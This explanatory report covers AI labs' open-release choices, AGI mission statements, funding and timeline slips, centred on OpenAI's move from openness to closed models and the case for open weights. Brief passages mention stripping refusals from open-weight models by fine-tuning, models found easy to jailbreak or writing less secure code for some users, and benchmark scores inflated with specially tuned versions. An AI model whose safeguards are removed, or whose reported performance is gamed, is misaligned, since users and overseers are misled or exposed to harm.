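# Open Release, AGI Missions and Investor Expectations at AI Labs

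## What openness, an AGI mission and a timeline slip are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though the exact threshold varies between labs and between contracts. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek are all trying to build it, or something like it under another name, and all but DeepSeek include a benefit to people in general in their statements of purpose. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their best ones, and Meta has switched between the two approaches. The work is very costly, and much of the money comes from investors who expect the technology and the revenue to arrive roughly when the labs say they will.

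### What a lab can release

To train a model, computers process a very large body of data and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs are good. A lab can publish the weights, the data, the code or the ideas separately. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, argued for deciding item by item, since both complete openness and complete secrecy seemed bad.

Software tools are the least contentious thing to release. In 2016, OpenAI published Gym, a collection of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, the method in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The tasks ranged from balancing a pole on a cart to playing Atari games. In each one, the program sends an action and gets back an observation and a reward. Researchers anywhere could test algorithms on the same tasks and compare scores, but they had to supply the algorithms and computers themselves.

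A lab that publishes a paper gives away an idea. In 2017 Google researchers published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Building a working system from a paper can be hard because, as Krakovna pointed out, so much depends on tuning the training settings. Meta shared more than a paper in 2022, when it published the logbook of the training run for its OPT model, one of the releases that Lambert lists in *Open Language Models* (2026).

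Releasing code makes it easier for others to turn an idea into a working system. In early 2025 DeepSeek put three repositories of infrastructure code online. According to The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025), they shed light on how it had built its models so cheaply. Outsiders with enough chips can copy engineering savings of that kind, but to repeat a whole training run they would also need the code that filtered the data and the exact settings.

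Releasing a model's weights gives outsiders the finished model. DeepSeek released the weights of R1, its reasoning model, in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and resell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. A hospital or a bank can run R1 on its own machines without paying DeepSeek or sending data outside the building. It can also train the model further on its own documents ("fine-tuning"), which takes far less computing power than the original training run. Others can use fine-tuning to remove the model's refusals.

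Releasing the training data lets outsiders check what a model learned from. They can search it for test questions that leaked in and inflated the model's score, or for the source of a false claim in its output. The nonprofit research group EleutherAI released its Pythia models in 2023 in a range of sizes, with both data and code, so that researchers could study how models change with size.

Labs publish safety methods too. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic cited its research with the firm AE Studio on "modular training strategies" as a possible way to make such models safer. Other developers can apply a published method or try to break it. Safety research can also advance capabilities. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a technique for training AI on human preferences, largely with safety in mind, and OpenAI later used it to turn a raw language model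 into ChatGPT.

The last kind of openness is publishing plans. NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Has A Plan To Ensure AI Benefits Everyone* covers a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out how AGI's benefits should spread. Governments can prepare for what such a document describes and critics can hold the company to it, though nobody can build anything with it. Krakovna, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, classed goals and forecasts as "strategic" information, which they considered probably good to share in both the short and the long run. Bostrom found technical information harder to judge, because sharing it helps at first but may later intensify a race.

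### Why weights are not just another tool

Krakovna's 2016 list of technical items covered papers, data and source code, but not weights. She worried that somebody would release all the code needed to run an AGI. With today's models, most of the expense is in the training run, which produces the weights. Someone who downloads a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence, gets the result of training that another company paid for, while someone who downloads Gym still has to pay for all the training.

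Neither release can be undone once copies are in circulation, but the consequences are unequal. If a closed model turns out to help people write malware, its owner can retrain it, watch for suspicious use and cut off accounts, whereas the owner of an open-weight model can do none of this to the copies already out. Anthropic makes this point and has a commercial reason to, since it sells closed models. But CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University that sells no models, also concluded that an opened model "cannot later be closed or effectively contained."

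How much this matters depends on what the model can do and, because large models need expensive machines, on who is downloading it. Anthropic itself calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good." Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared models using an index that combines many tests. The best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored twenty-three below. Publishing the weights of the largest models therefore helps companies and governments more than it helps people with laptops.

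### Open-weight and open-source

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit behind the standard definition of open-source software, defines an AI system as open source only if anyone is free to use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. To make this possible, the developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Some of the training data may stay private. For example, a developer that cannot legally share certain records may describe them fully instead. People often use "open source" more loosely, for any model they can download.

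Lambert's standard for openness is slightly different and requires the training data along with the code. OLMo, a family of models that Lambert helped build at the research institute Ai2, meets this standard. Outsiders can repeat OLMo's training, change one ingredient and see what happens, which they couldn't do with only the finished weights. Nvidia's Nemotron models partly meet the standard, since much of their data is public but not all.

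Most open models release much less than OLMo does. Mozilla checked sixteen notable releases in August 2026 and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative wants. Fuller release is technically possible, since Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released a national model with its data and training code. Developers more likely hold back because of incentives. A full list of sources exposes a developer to copyright suits, and a good recipe would help competitors with their next model as well as this one, while the weights alone are enough to win users.

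Some models also fall short on licensing. Alibaba's Qwen models, like DeepSeek's, have come with standard permissive terms. But Meta's Muse Spark Open and Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, require companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement once they pass $20 million in revenue. Meta's Llama licences added an acceptable-use policy and a requirement to display "Built with Llama." Lambert does not count terms like these as open-source and notes that many have never come before a court.

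The term "open-source" is still used loosely. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) applies it to Muse Glimmer, a group of small models for laptops, and reports Mark Zuckerberg's case for American "open-source AI." Meta's promise for its larger Muse Spark 1.2 was to release the weights.

### Distillation

Other developers can copy some of a model's abilities even when its weights are private. In distillation, a developer sends a large number of prompts to a strong model, collects the answers and trains a second model to answer the same way. This doesn't require the weights, so it works on a closed model through its ordinary paid interface. It is also cheaper than training from scratch, because the answers contain some of what the strong model learned in its own expensive training.

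The dispute over distillation is about distilling someone else's models. Labs routinely distil their own large models into small ones without objection. In a July 2026 open letter defending open weights, quoted by the software developer Willison, technology companies called distillation "a widely used technique for model improvement, evaluation, and validation" and asked policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. Anthropic, which did not sign, wants governments to crack down on "industrial-scale" distillation, which it believes lets Chinese labs build better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow.

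### What the labs say they are for

OpenAI's mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." Willison's *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (2026) shows that the company cut a longer statement down to this one sentence in 2024. OpenAI describes AGI in two different ways. Its *About* page explains AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans," while its Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." A system could meet the Charter's definition by doing most paid jobs better than people and still be worse than them at many other things.

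The other three differ in substance. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity." This purpose carries some legal weight because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay, gives the company's aim as "personal superintelligence for everyone." DeepSeek's motto is to "unravel the mystery of AGI with curiosity," with no mention of who should benefit.

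None of these sentences specifies who should hold the technology. A company could own the world's only AGI, let nobody else use it, and still fit OpenAI's mission as written, and arguably Anthropic's, if it gave medicines and dividends to every household. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) rejects such a future and wants general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible." Yet most people would get access through an account rather than a copy of the model. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025, but it keeps the weights of its leading models private and decides what those models may do. Much of Zuckerberg's plan works the same way, with free versions for billions of people and an auction for extra computing power, though Meta also publishes some weights.

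Anthropic's filing is more explicit about control, at least of the company. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board, and a founder-owned entity will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. So a small group under legal duties makes the decisions, even though the benefit goes to humanity.

DeepSeek's motto doesn't mention humanity, yet the lab goes furthest in releasing its models openly. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in 2026 that the company would probably keep its most advanced models open, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of leaked minutes from the same four-hour meeting, adds that the dangers of AGI never came up.

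### Who pays for the research

Labs draw on four main sources of money. Donations can start a lab, as they did for OpenAI when it was a nonprofit in 2015, but they have not come close to covering the cost of frontier models. Equity brings in far more. Investors buy a share of the company in the hope that it will be worth more later. Michigan Public's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion after one such round, and OpenAI's at $852 billion. In a cloud deal, a company that rents out data centers invests in the lab, and the lab spends heavily on that company's machines. The State of AI, an industry site, names Amazon and Google as Anthropic's two largest backers, and both also supply it with computing. The fourth source is sales, mostly subscriptions and fees for each use of a model through an API, the interface that lets other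 software call it. An open-weight lab can earn these fees too, since many customers would rather pay DeepSeek to run its model than buy the hardware. A parent company's other business can replace these sources. Meta's AI spending depends on advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter according to PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*.

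### Four ways to be late

A timeline slip happens when a capability, a product or a revenue figure arrives later than investors were led to expect. Sometimes the technology does not work yet. In April 2019 Elon Musk told Tesla's investors to expect more than a million driverless taxis on the road in 2020. Tesla took its first paying robotaxi passengers in June 2025, in one city, with an employee in the front seat. A slip is harder to prove when the promise is about AGI. Zuckerberg writes that people will use superintelligence "in the next few years," without giving a firm date, and a lab with more than one definition of AGI can choose which one to say it has met.

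A product can also ship late when the underlying technology is sound and competitors are already selling it. Such a delay is stronger evidence about the company than about the field. TechYes' *Meta muse spark ai model launch rollout* refers to the "delayed and disappointing release" of Meta's Llama 4 in 2025, after which Zuckerberg reorganized the company's AI work.

Revenue can lag behind spending even when the models improve on schedule. Altman acknowledges that OpenAI looks "weird" for "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small." Spending first is normal for a growing company, and it becomes a slip only if the sales haven't come by the time the bills are due. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts roughly $800 billion in commitments by Anthropic to buy computing power, against revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that quarter's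 rate, the commitments equal about twelve years of sales, so the plan depends on growth. Revenue had risen 45% in three months, but Mowshowitz still called this "not good growth" because expectations were higher.

Finally, a lab may hold something back on purpose. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, but withheld the full weights for fear of misuse, and released larger versions in stages until November. Altman now calls the fear "a misplaced worry," though he says OpenAI learned from the episode to release its systems step by step. A delay of this kind doesn't show that the technology has stalled. But investors may struggle to recognize one, because a lab with a disappointing model also has reason to describe its delay as caution.

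## What OpenAI promised about openness and how it changed

OpenAI, which now sells access to its best models, started in December 2015 as a nonprofit lab that planned to give its research away. Elon Musk, who originally co-chaired the lab with Sam Altman and helped fund it, considers the change a betrayal. OpenAI's leaders reply that Musk agreed within a month of the launch that it would share less over time. OpenAI's announcement, legal papers and founders' emails differ on how much it would share, so both sides can find support in them.

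### The launch announcement

The only firm promise about openness in OpenAI's launch post (2015) was that any patents "will be shared with the world." Researchers would merely be "strongly encouraged to publish their work," so the lab could hold a paper back without breaking a promise. The post covered papers, blog posts and code but not model weights, which Krakovna's list the following year also left out.

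OpenAI also said it believed AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible." That is the wording on its website today, but the original probably included the word "safely." *OpenAI Announced* (Brockman and Sutskever, 2015), a copy of the post that the Future of Life Institute put online on launch day, has "as is possible safely." (Greg Brockman was OpenAI's first chief technology officer and Ilya Sutskever its research director.) MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published a day after the launch, also has "safely." *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015), a critical blog post of December 17, quotes the phrase without it. OpenAI may therefore have cut the word within a week, unless Alexander was abridging. Readers of the current page can't see, as readers on the first day could, that safety might limit what the lab gave away.

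The founders had considered a broader commitment. In drafts from December 8, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk and Altman each wrote of disseminating AI technology "as broadly as possible." The post published three days later had no such phrase about the lab's own work. Musk told Altman that the opening needed so much care because "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent."

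Altman promised more in conversation than OpenAI did in writing. He told the journalist Steven Levy, in an interview that Alexander quotes, that "any of the work that we do will be available to everyone." Taken literally, this would cover every model OpenAI has built since. In its certificate of incorporation, which it later attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) in California, OpenAI undertook only to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable." The certificate does not define "when applicable," so a breach would be hard to prove.

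Andrej Karpathy, one of the founding researchers, was more careful than Altman. In *Inside OpenAI*, Fan (2015) asked him what would happen if the lab found an algorithm that could lead to superintelligence. Karpathy answered, "We are not obligated to share everything," and said the name was in that sense "a misnomer," though the lab would share by default. He gave this interview before Sutskever wrote the email that OpenAI now cites.

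### The founders' emails

In private, the founders had left room for secrecy from the start. In June 2015 Altman proposed to Musk "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't," and Musk replied "Agree on all." In November Altman planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. He also planned to refer to the rule in employment contracts. But the bylaws that took effect on January 4, 2016 contain no such clause.

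Sutskever's email dates from two days earlier. An acquaintance of Musk's had sent him Alexander's post with a warning that open-sourcing AI might be dangerous, and Musk forwarded it to his colleagues. Sutskever accepted much of the argument. He reasoned that if AI improves very suddenly (a "hard takeoff") and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. So he wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as the lab gets closer to building AI. He took the "Open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it exists, "but it's totally OK to not share the science." He still thought sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes." Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

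This exchange was a private conversation, not a board decision, so it didn't bind OpenAI, but it is good evidence of what Sutskever thought and what Musk had read. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concludes from it that openness "was mostly a recruiting tactic." Recruitment is the only reason Sutskever gives for sharing in the meantime. However, Altman had told Musk the previous June that a "distributed version of the future" seemed the safest, when there was no team yet and no audience to impress. Altman, at least, seems to have believed in spreading AI's power, which is compatible with keeping the science private.

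In March 2016 a fact checker from Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman drafted a reply that this was the best approach "in the short term," but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved the draft with "Sounds good." The following month, when OpenAI released Gym, Brockman said publicly that the lab might not open-source everything it made.

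A researcher who followed these interviews in early 2016 could therefore have known that OpenAI might withhold something dangerous. The same researcher would have had much more trouble guessing that its research director, Sutskever, expected secrecy to grow as the work advanced, or that he valued openness partly as a way to hire people. Musk knew both things from Sutskever's email. It was addressed to Musk and Altman, not to the other donors, who gave the nonprofit more than $90 million, twice as much as Musk did, according to OpenAI (2024). The public could not read the email until OpenAI released it in March 2024.

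### The tax filings

In September 2016, eight months after Sutskever's email, OpenAI applied to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for tax exemption. It wrote that regularly sharing its research with the public "is central to the mission of OpenAI," according to *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, an Associated Press report published by ABC News. OpenAI also wrote that it would share its software "under open source software licenses" and had no plans to develop commercial products, but that it intended to keep ownership of its intellectual property.

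These statements are harder to reconcile with the email than anything in the launch post, because a research director who thinks it is fine not to share the science doesn't regard sharing it as central to the mission. But an application describes an organization's plans at the time, and nonprofits are allowed to change their plans. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told the Associated Press that OpenAI had to report changes in its plans and structure on its annual returns, and that it had done so.

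Each tax return has a field for the organization's mission, which Willison points out the IRS can use to judge whether the organization still deserves its tax exemption. He extracted OpenAI's entries for 2016 to 2024, which use six different wordings. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) printed the entries in full.

| Tax years | Wording or change |
|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | OpenAI wants to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way" |
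| 2018–2019 | Drops that sentence, including the aim of building AI "as part of a larger community" |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" from "benefit humanity as a whole" |
| 2021 | Replaces "help the world build safe AI technology" with "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022–2023 | Adds that AI should "safely" benefit humanity |
| 2024 | Keeps one sentence, on ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

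OpenAI had repeated the sharing sentence, in slightly different words, to California's attorney general in August 2017. It files each return after the tax year ends, so the deletion for 2018 dates from 2019 at the earliest. The 2021 edit is also relevant to openness, because OpenAI now described itself as building AI rather than helping others to build it. A separate aim, to see AI's benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible," stayed until the return for 2023. For several years, the filings therefore matched Sutskever's distinction almost exactly, because they committed OpenAI to sharing the benefits but not the science.

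Gioino quotes OpenAI's published explanation for the rewording: "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal." That is a reasonable defence of the short mission, but it doesn't explain why the lab stopped wanting to share its plans.

### The Charter

OpenAI had come closer to an explanation in its Charter of April 2018, which said that it was publishing most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future." It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. The Charter made much of Sutskever's private view public after a little over two years, so anyone who joined or gave money from then on had been warned that OpenAI expected to publish less.

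The Charter's only stated reason for publishing less is safety and security. By the time OpenAI published it, the founders also had a financial reason. They had realized in early 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars a year, according to OpenAI's 2024 account, and by the end of that year they and Musk had decided to create a for-profit entity. A company that must repay investors has a motive not to give its main product away. The Charter mentions "substantial resources," but in a passage about conflicts of interest, not the one about publishing. Sutskever had given the safety reason a year before the founders realized how much money they would need, so it wasn't invented to cover that need.

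### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI first acted on the Charter's forecast with the staged release of GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights and could continue a one-line prompt into a plausible news story. In February 2019 it published a version less than a tenth of the full size because it feared the model would be used for fake news, impersonation and spam. The announcement quoted the Charter's publishing clause. By August two computer scientists from Brown University had trained their own copy for about $50,000, which made withholding the full model less useful. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

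Safety concerns fit the record well as OpenAI's reason for withholding GPT-2. The company set up its capped-profit arm within weeks of that decision, but it would hardly have given the full model away nine months later if it had meant to sell it.

OpenAI's reasons for withholding its models changed with GPT-3. In May 2020 it published a detailed paper on the model, which had 175 billion weights, but didn't release the weights. In June it opened an API, which customers would soon have to pay to use. OpenAI said at the launch that sales would help fund its research, that models this large were too expensive for most people to run, and that an API would let it respond to misuse. It listed funding first, though neither Sutskever's email nor the Charter's publishing clause had mentioned money. The running costs are a weaker reason, because universities and large companies could have afforded them.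 In September OpenAI gave Microsoft, which could both run the model and pay for it, an exclusive licence to the underlying technology.

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it also kept most of the science private. It left the model's size, data and training method out of the technical report, citing both competition and safety. A year later, Musk's lawsuit alleged that OpenAI kept these details secret for commercial reasons, The Decoder reported. Sutskever had partly conceded this at the launch, when he told The Verge that competition was the bigger reason for the time being, though he expected safety to become the bigger one.

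Altman wrote in a February 2023 post, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, that OpenAI had been "wrong in our original thinking about openness." It had once thought it should release everything, he wrote, but was now looking for safe ways to share access to its systems and their benefits. Sutskever told The Verge much the same that spring and called open-sourcing very powerful AI a bad idea.

### Open weights again

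OpenAI kept its best models closed, but its leaders considered releasing a weaker one. In an October 2022 email to the board, a trial exhibit that Willison (2026) quotes, Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it before Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, or anyone else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded."

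Other executives discussed open source in similar terms. In text messages from 2022, reproduced in TechYes' *Highlights Musk v Altman OpenAI*, Sutskever worried that the company wasn't "going far enough to really hurt stability." Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, saw a chance to set standards for developers who were "hungry to build things," keep OpenAI's lead and reduce competition. Safety concerns hardly explain these plans. GPT-3 was more than two years old, and a release would have done OpenAI little harm while taking away a rival's main attraction.

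OpenAI released no open-weight language model for almost three more years. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, and within weeks Altman told Reddit users that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights (Willison, 2025). He added that not all of his colleagues agreed and that it wasn't the company's highest priority.

The result was gpt-oss, which came out in August 2025 in two sizes. The larger runs on a single data center chip and the smaller on a good laptop. Both have a permissive licence, but OpenAI kept the training data private. In July it had postponed the release for more safety tests, because it could not take the weights back once they were published. In testing, it trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that this version still fell short of its own threshold for high risk. In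 October it added gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that sort content according to a written policy.

Altman presented gpt-oss as a way to let people control their own AI and to have the world build on American models with democratic values. Competition with DeepSeek and other Chinese labs is implicit in the second reason. As in the 2022 proposal, OpenAI gave away a model weaker than its best. Two days later it launched the stronger GPT-5 and kept its weights private. But the 2022 emails predate gpt-oss by three years and don't prove that OpenAI released it to keep money from rivals.

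OpenAI replaced openness with access through an account, and that access also has limits. In his 2026 principles, Altman foresees periods when OpenAI will have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience." ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* interprets this as reserving a right to restrict who can use the models.

### A broken promise or a plan announced late

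Musk complained in a February 2023 tweet that the open-source nonprofit he had helped to create had become "a closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft," as quoted in Fortune's *Elon Musk jerk but talent magnet for OpenAI early on* (2023). The best evidence that OpenAI broke a promise is its IRS application and Altman's interview with Levy, where OpenAI described sharing as a plan and not just as something it would encourage. But Musk can't easily say that he was misled, because he replied "Yup" to Sutskever's email. His own AI company, xAI, hasn't always been open either. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him at the 2026 trial whether xAI had open-sourced its advanced models, he answered "No, but it will," according to TechYes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. The researchers who joined for the freedom to publish, and the donors who never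 saw the email, have a stronger complaint than Musk does.

OpenAI defended itself in 2024 by arguing, in effect, that it had followed a plan. It quoted Sutskever's email to show that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI." The main text of its post ended the quotation just before the words about recruitment, but the company had released the whole email, so TheWrap could print those words that week.

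A bigger difficulty for OpenAI is that its leaders had said the year before that their original thinking about openness was wrong. If they had always planned to stop being open, they had no such mistake to admit, especially Sutskever. Both accounts can be true only if the founders expected to stay open until AGI was near, then stopped sooner than they had intended. Sutskever's phrase "short and possibly medium term" is consistent with this, and OpenAI withheld GPT-3 less than five years after he wrote it.

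OpenAI's reasons for secrecy also changed. In 2015 and 2016, the founders cited danger as the reason they might keep something secret permanently. OpenAI later added money and competition, which were a large part of its reasons for keeping GPT-3 and GPT-4 closed. The early record therefore supports OpenAI's claim that it reserved the right to withhold dangerous research. It gives much weaker support for withholding a model in order to sell it, which OpenAI had told the IRS it had no plans to do.

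WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that Musk's lawyer dated OpenAI's abandonment of open-sourcing to Microsoft's $10 billion deal in 2023. That date is too late, because OpenAI had been selling GPT-3 since 2020 and the sentence about sharing had been missing from its tax returns for years. The jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). It did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

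## The case that open release serves the mission

People who want labs to release their models argue that openness keeps a few companies from controlling AGI, lets outsiders find faults, speeds up research and protects users from losing access. These arguments are independent, and they don't all call for the same kind of release. For example, a lab can help research by publishing papers, but it has to release the weights to protect users from losing access.

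### The letter of July 24, 2026

Much of the AI industry endorsed these arguments in an open letter to US policymakers. The first version, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and Hugging Face, the site where developers share most open models. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to widen access to computing power. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 eventual signatories and thinks they wanted to prevent a ban or limits on safety grounds. Google and OpenAI signed late. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, that left Anthropic as the only frontier lab to decline. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never called for a ban.

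The letter doesn't commit its signatories to releasing a model, so Google and OpenAI could support it and keep selling access to their best models.

Many of the other signatories would make money from open weights. Microsoft's copy of the letter (2026) lists the chip companies NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, the cloud sellers Amazon and CoreWeave, and firms like Together AI that run other developers' models for a fee. Someone who downloads a free model still has to buy or rent computers to run it. Lambert lists this motive first among the reasons people support open models, under "capitalism." Big companies want to "commoditize their complements," or make whatever customers need alongside their own product as cheap as possible. Chipmakers gain from free models much as carmakers gain from cheap petrol. The letter's request for more computing would help them too.

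Other signatories, such as Uber and Spotify, are more likely to buy AI than to sell it, so they want lower prices. EleutherAI, a nonprofit with no chips or cloud service to sell, also signed. Ai2 isn't on the list, although it releases more of its work than nearly every company that signed. Commercial interest probably explains why the letter drew so many companies so quickly. But a policy that enriches NVIDIA could also spread power or improve safety, so the signatories' motives don't determine whether their arguments are right.

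### Keeping AGI out of a few hands

Zuckerberg gives the fullest version of the argument about power in his August 2026 essay for Meta. People's values conflict, so a single superintelligence would have to put some people's values before others'. He thinks it could therefore never be benevolent to everyone, however well its owner designed it. He concludes that safety must come from many people having comparable AI and checking one another. In his example, someone who had the only superintelligent lawyer would win cases they deserved to lose. He expects that if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford better help.

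The letter's signatories argue on more economic grounds that competition between many developers keeps the gains from AI widely shared. Lambert's list includes a political worry: "How can we trust one group to govern this technology safely?"

These versions share three premises: AGI will give a large advantage to whoever controls it, no small group will reliably use that advantage for everyone, and releasing weights reduces the advantage. The third is the easiest to doubt, because people need computers to run a model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights that runs on two high-end Apple desktops with 512 gigabytes of memory each. A small business could buy those and let a few people use the model, but it couldn't run thousands of copies at once or train a successor. That difference will matter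 more as AI does more work unsupervised, since someone with a thousand times the computing power can run a thousand times as many copies. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity.

Zuckerberg concedes much of this. He writes that a self-improving AI might learn to use chips so efficiently that it outweighed everyone else combined with only a fraction of the world's computing. He proposes that Meta, the other frontier labs and the cloud companies build a great deal of computing and devote most of it to people's own goals. The balance of power would then depend on a few companies keeping their word, which is close to the situation he wants to avoid. He also relies on inequality to deal with crime, since he expects the police and other defenders to stay ahead of criminals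 who have the same models by having more computing and, in some cases, better models.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants a pause in advanced AI development, doubts that anyone could control such systems. Fortune (2026) quotes him asking what makes Meta think it could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable." Zuckerberg's essay partly answers this by arguing that people won't hand sensitive tasks to an agent they distrust, so if billions of people use personal agents, developers must have solved the problem of making AI follow people's goals. But people may well trust an agent that behaves properly in everyday tasks but would fail in a situation none of them has met.

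Open weights take away the owner's control over the model's price and rules. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) points out that any company with servers can offer an open model, and that competition between these hosts pushes the price down toward the cost of the computing. Developers could use Muse Spark Open through seven such hosts on the day it came out. Meta can't charge a monopoly price for it or decide alone what the model refuses to do. But the owners of chips and data centers keep their power, so the argument is strong against a monopoly of models and much weaker against a concentration of computing.

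The argument also requires open models to be nearly as good as closed ones. In Zuckerberg's courtroom example, a person with last year's superintelligent lawyer may still lose to an opponent with this year's.

### Letting outsiders find the faults

The letter's signatories argue that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect," whereas many researchers can examine an open one. They cite open-source software as a precedent. Zuckerberg's July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* does the same, comparing Meta's Llama models to Linux, the free operating system that now runs most of the internet's servers.

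The comparison with Linux only partly works. A programmer can find a faulty line in the Linux code and propose a correction, and once the maintainers accept it, users can install the update. Nobody can find a dangerous behavior by reading a model's 816 billion numbers, and there is no faulty line to correct. If the developer trains a better version, people who have already adapted the old one may never switch.

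Outsiders can do much more with a model's weights than with a paid interface. They can test the model as often as they like without asking its owner, measure what happens inside it as it answers, and fine-tune away its refusals to see what it would do without them. They can also keep an exact copy so that others can repeat their experiments, which is difficult with a closed model that its owner may change or retire.

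Such checks exposed a problem with Meta's own Llama 4. After its release in April 2025, developers who ran the model found it weaker than its published scores had led them to expect. Meta later admitted that it had used specially tuned, unreleased versions to raise some of those scores (Fortune, 2026). Independent testers have also found that Chinese open models are much easier than American ones to "jailbreak," or talk out of their safety rules, according to the Manhattan Institute. Several of the models also wrote less secure code for some kinds of user than for others. A model's owner could easily miss that second fault, or prefer not to publish it.

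Researchers can answer more questions when they have the training data too. EleutherAI trained its Pythia models on public text in a recorded order and saved 154 snapshots of each model during training. Its researchers used these to test whether a model is more likely to memorize text that appears late in training, and found that the order made little difference. Nobody outside OpenAI could run that test on GPT-4. Ai2's OLMoTrace tool finds passages in the training data that match an OLMo model's answer word for word. EleutherAI made the general case for open release in 2021, arguing that rich companies would build large language models whatever it did, so safety researchers elsewhere needed some they could study.

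Finding a fault in an open model doesn't fix the copies people have already downloaded. Hedlin supports open release but wants the United States to develop guardrails that are hard to strip out and ways to remove dangerous abilities before release. If he is right that the important repairs must come first, scrutiny after release mostly benefits the next model.

The signatories also argue that because attackers already use advanced AI, defenders need similarly capable models to find and repair weaknesses. This second safety argument doesn't depend on anyone inspecting the weights. Zuckerberg says Hugging Face relied on widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities during a recent security incident. A closed lab could also give defenders access, but they would then depend on its permission and on a model that might refuse to help with anything resembling an attack.

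### Faster research and better recruits

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave his reasons for openness in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. Asked how he would protect the company if rivals could copy everything it published, Liang replied that "moats created by closed source are temporary" and that OpenAI's secrecy hadn't stopped others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's real protection was its team, which learns things from the work that others can't learn from reading its papers. He said the company lost nothing by publishing, and its researchers had the satisfaction of seeing others follow them. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that DeepSeek would not go closed source.

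DeepSeek had recently published a new design for attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the ones before it. The design cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of what the usual method needs. Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee, applied the paper's training setup to his own models, and Moonshot later used the attention design in Kimi K2. Publication saved other developers months of work, but it also gave DeepSeek a stronger competitor, so "nothing" understated what DeepSeek lost.

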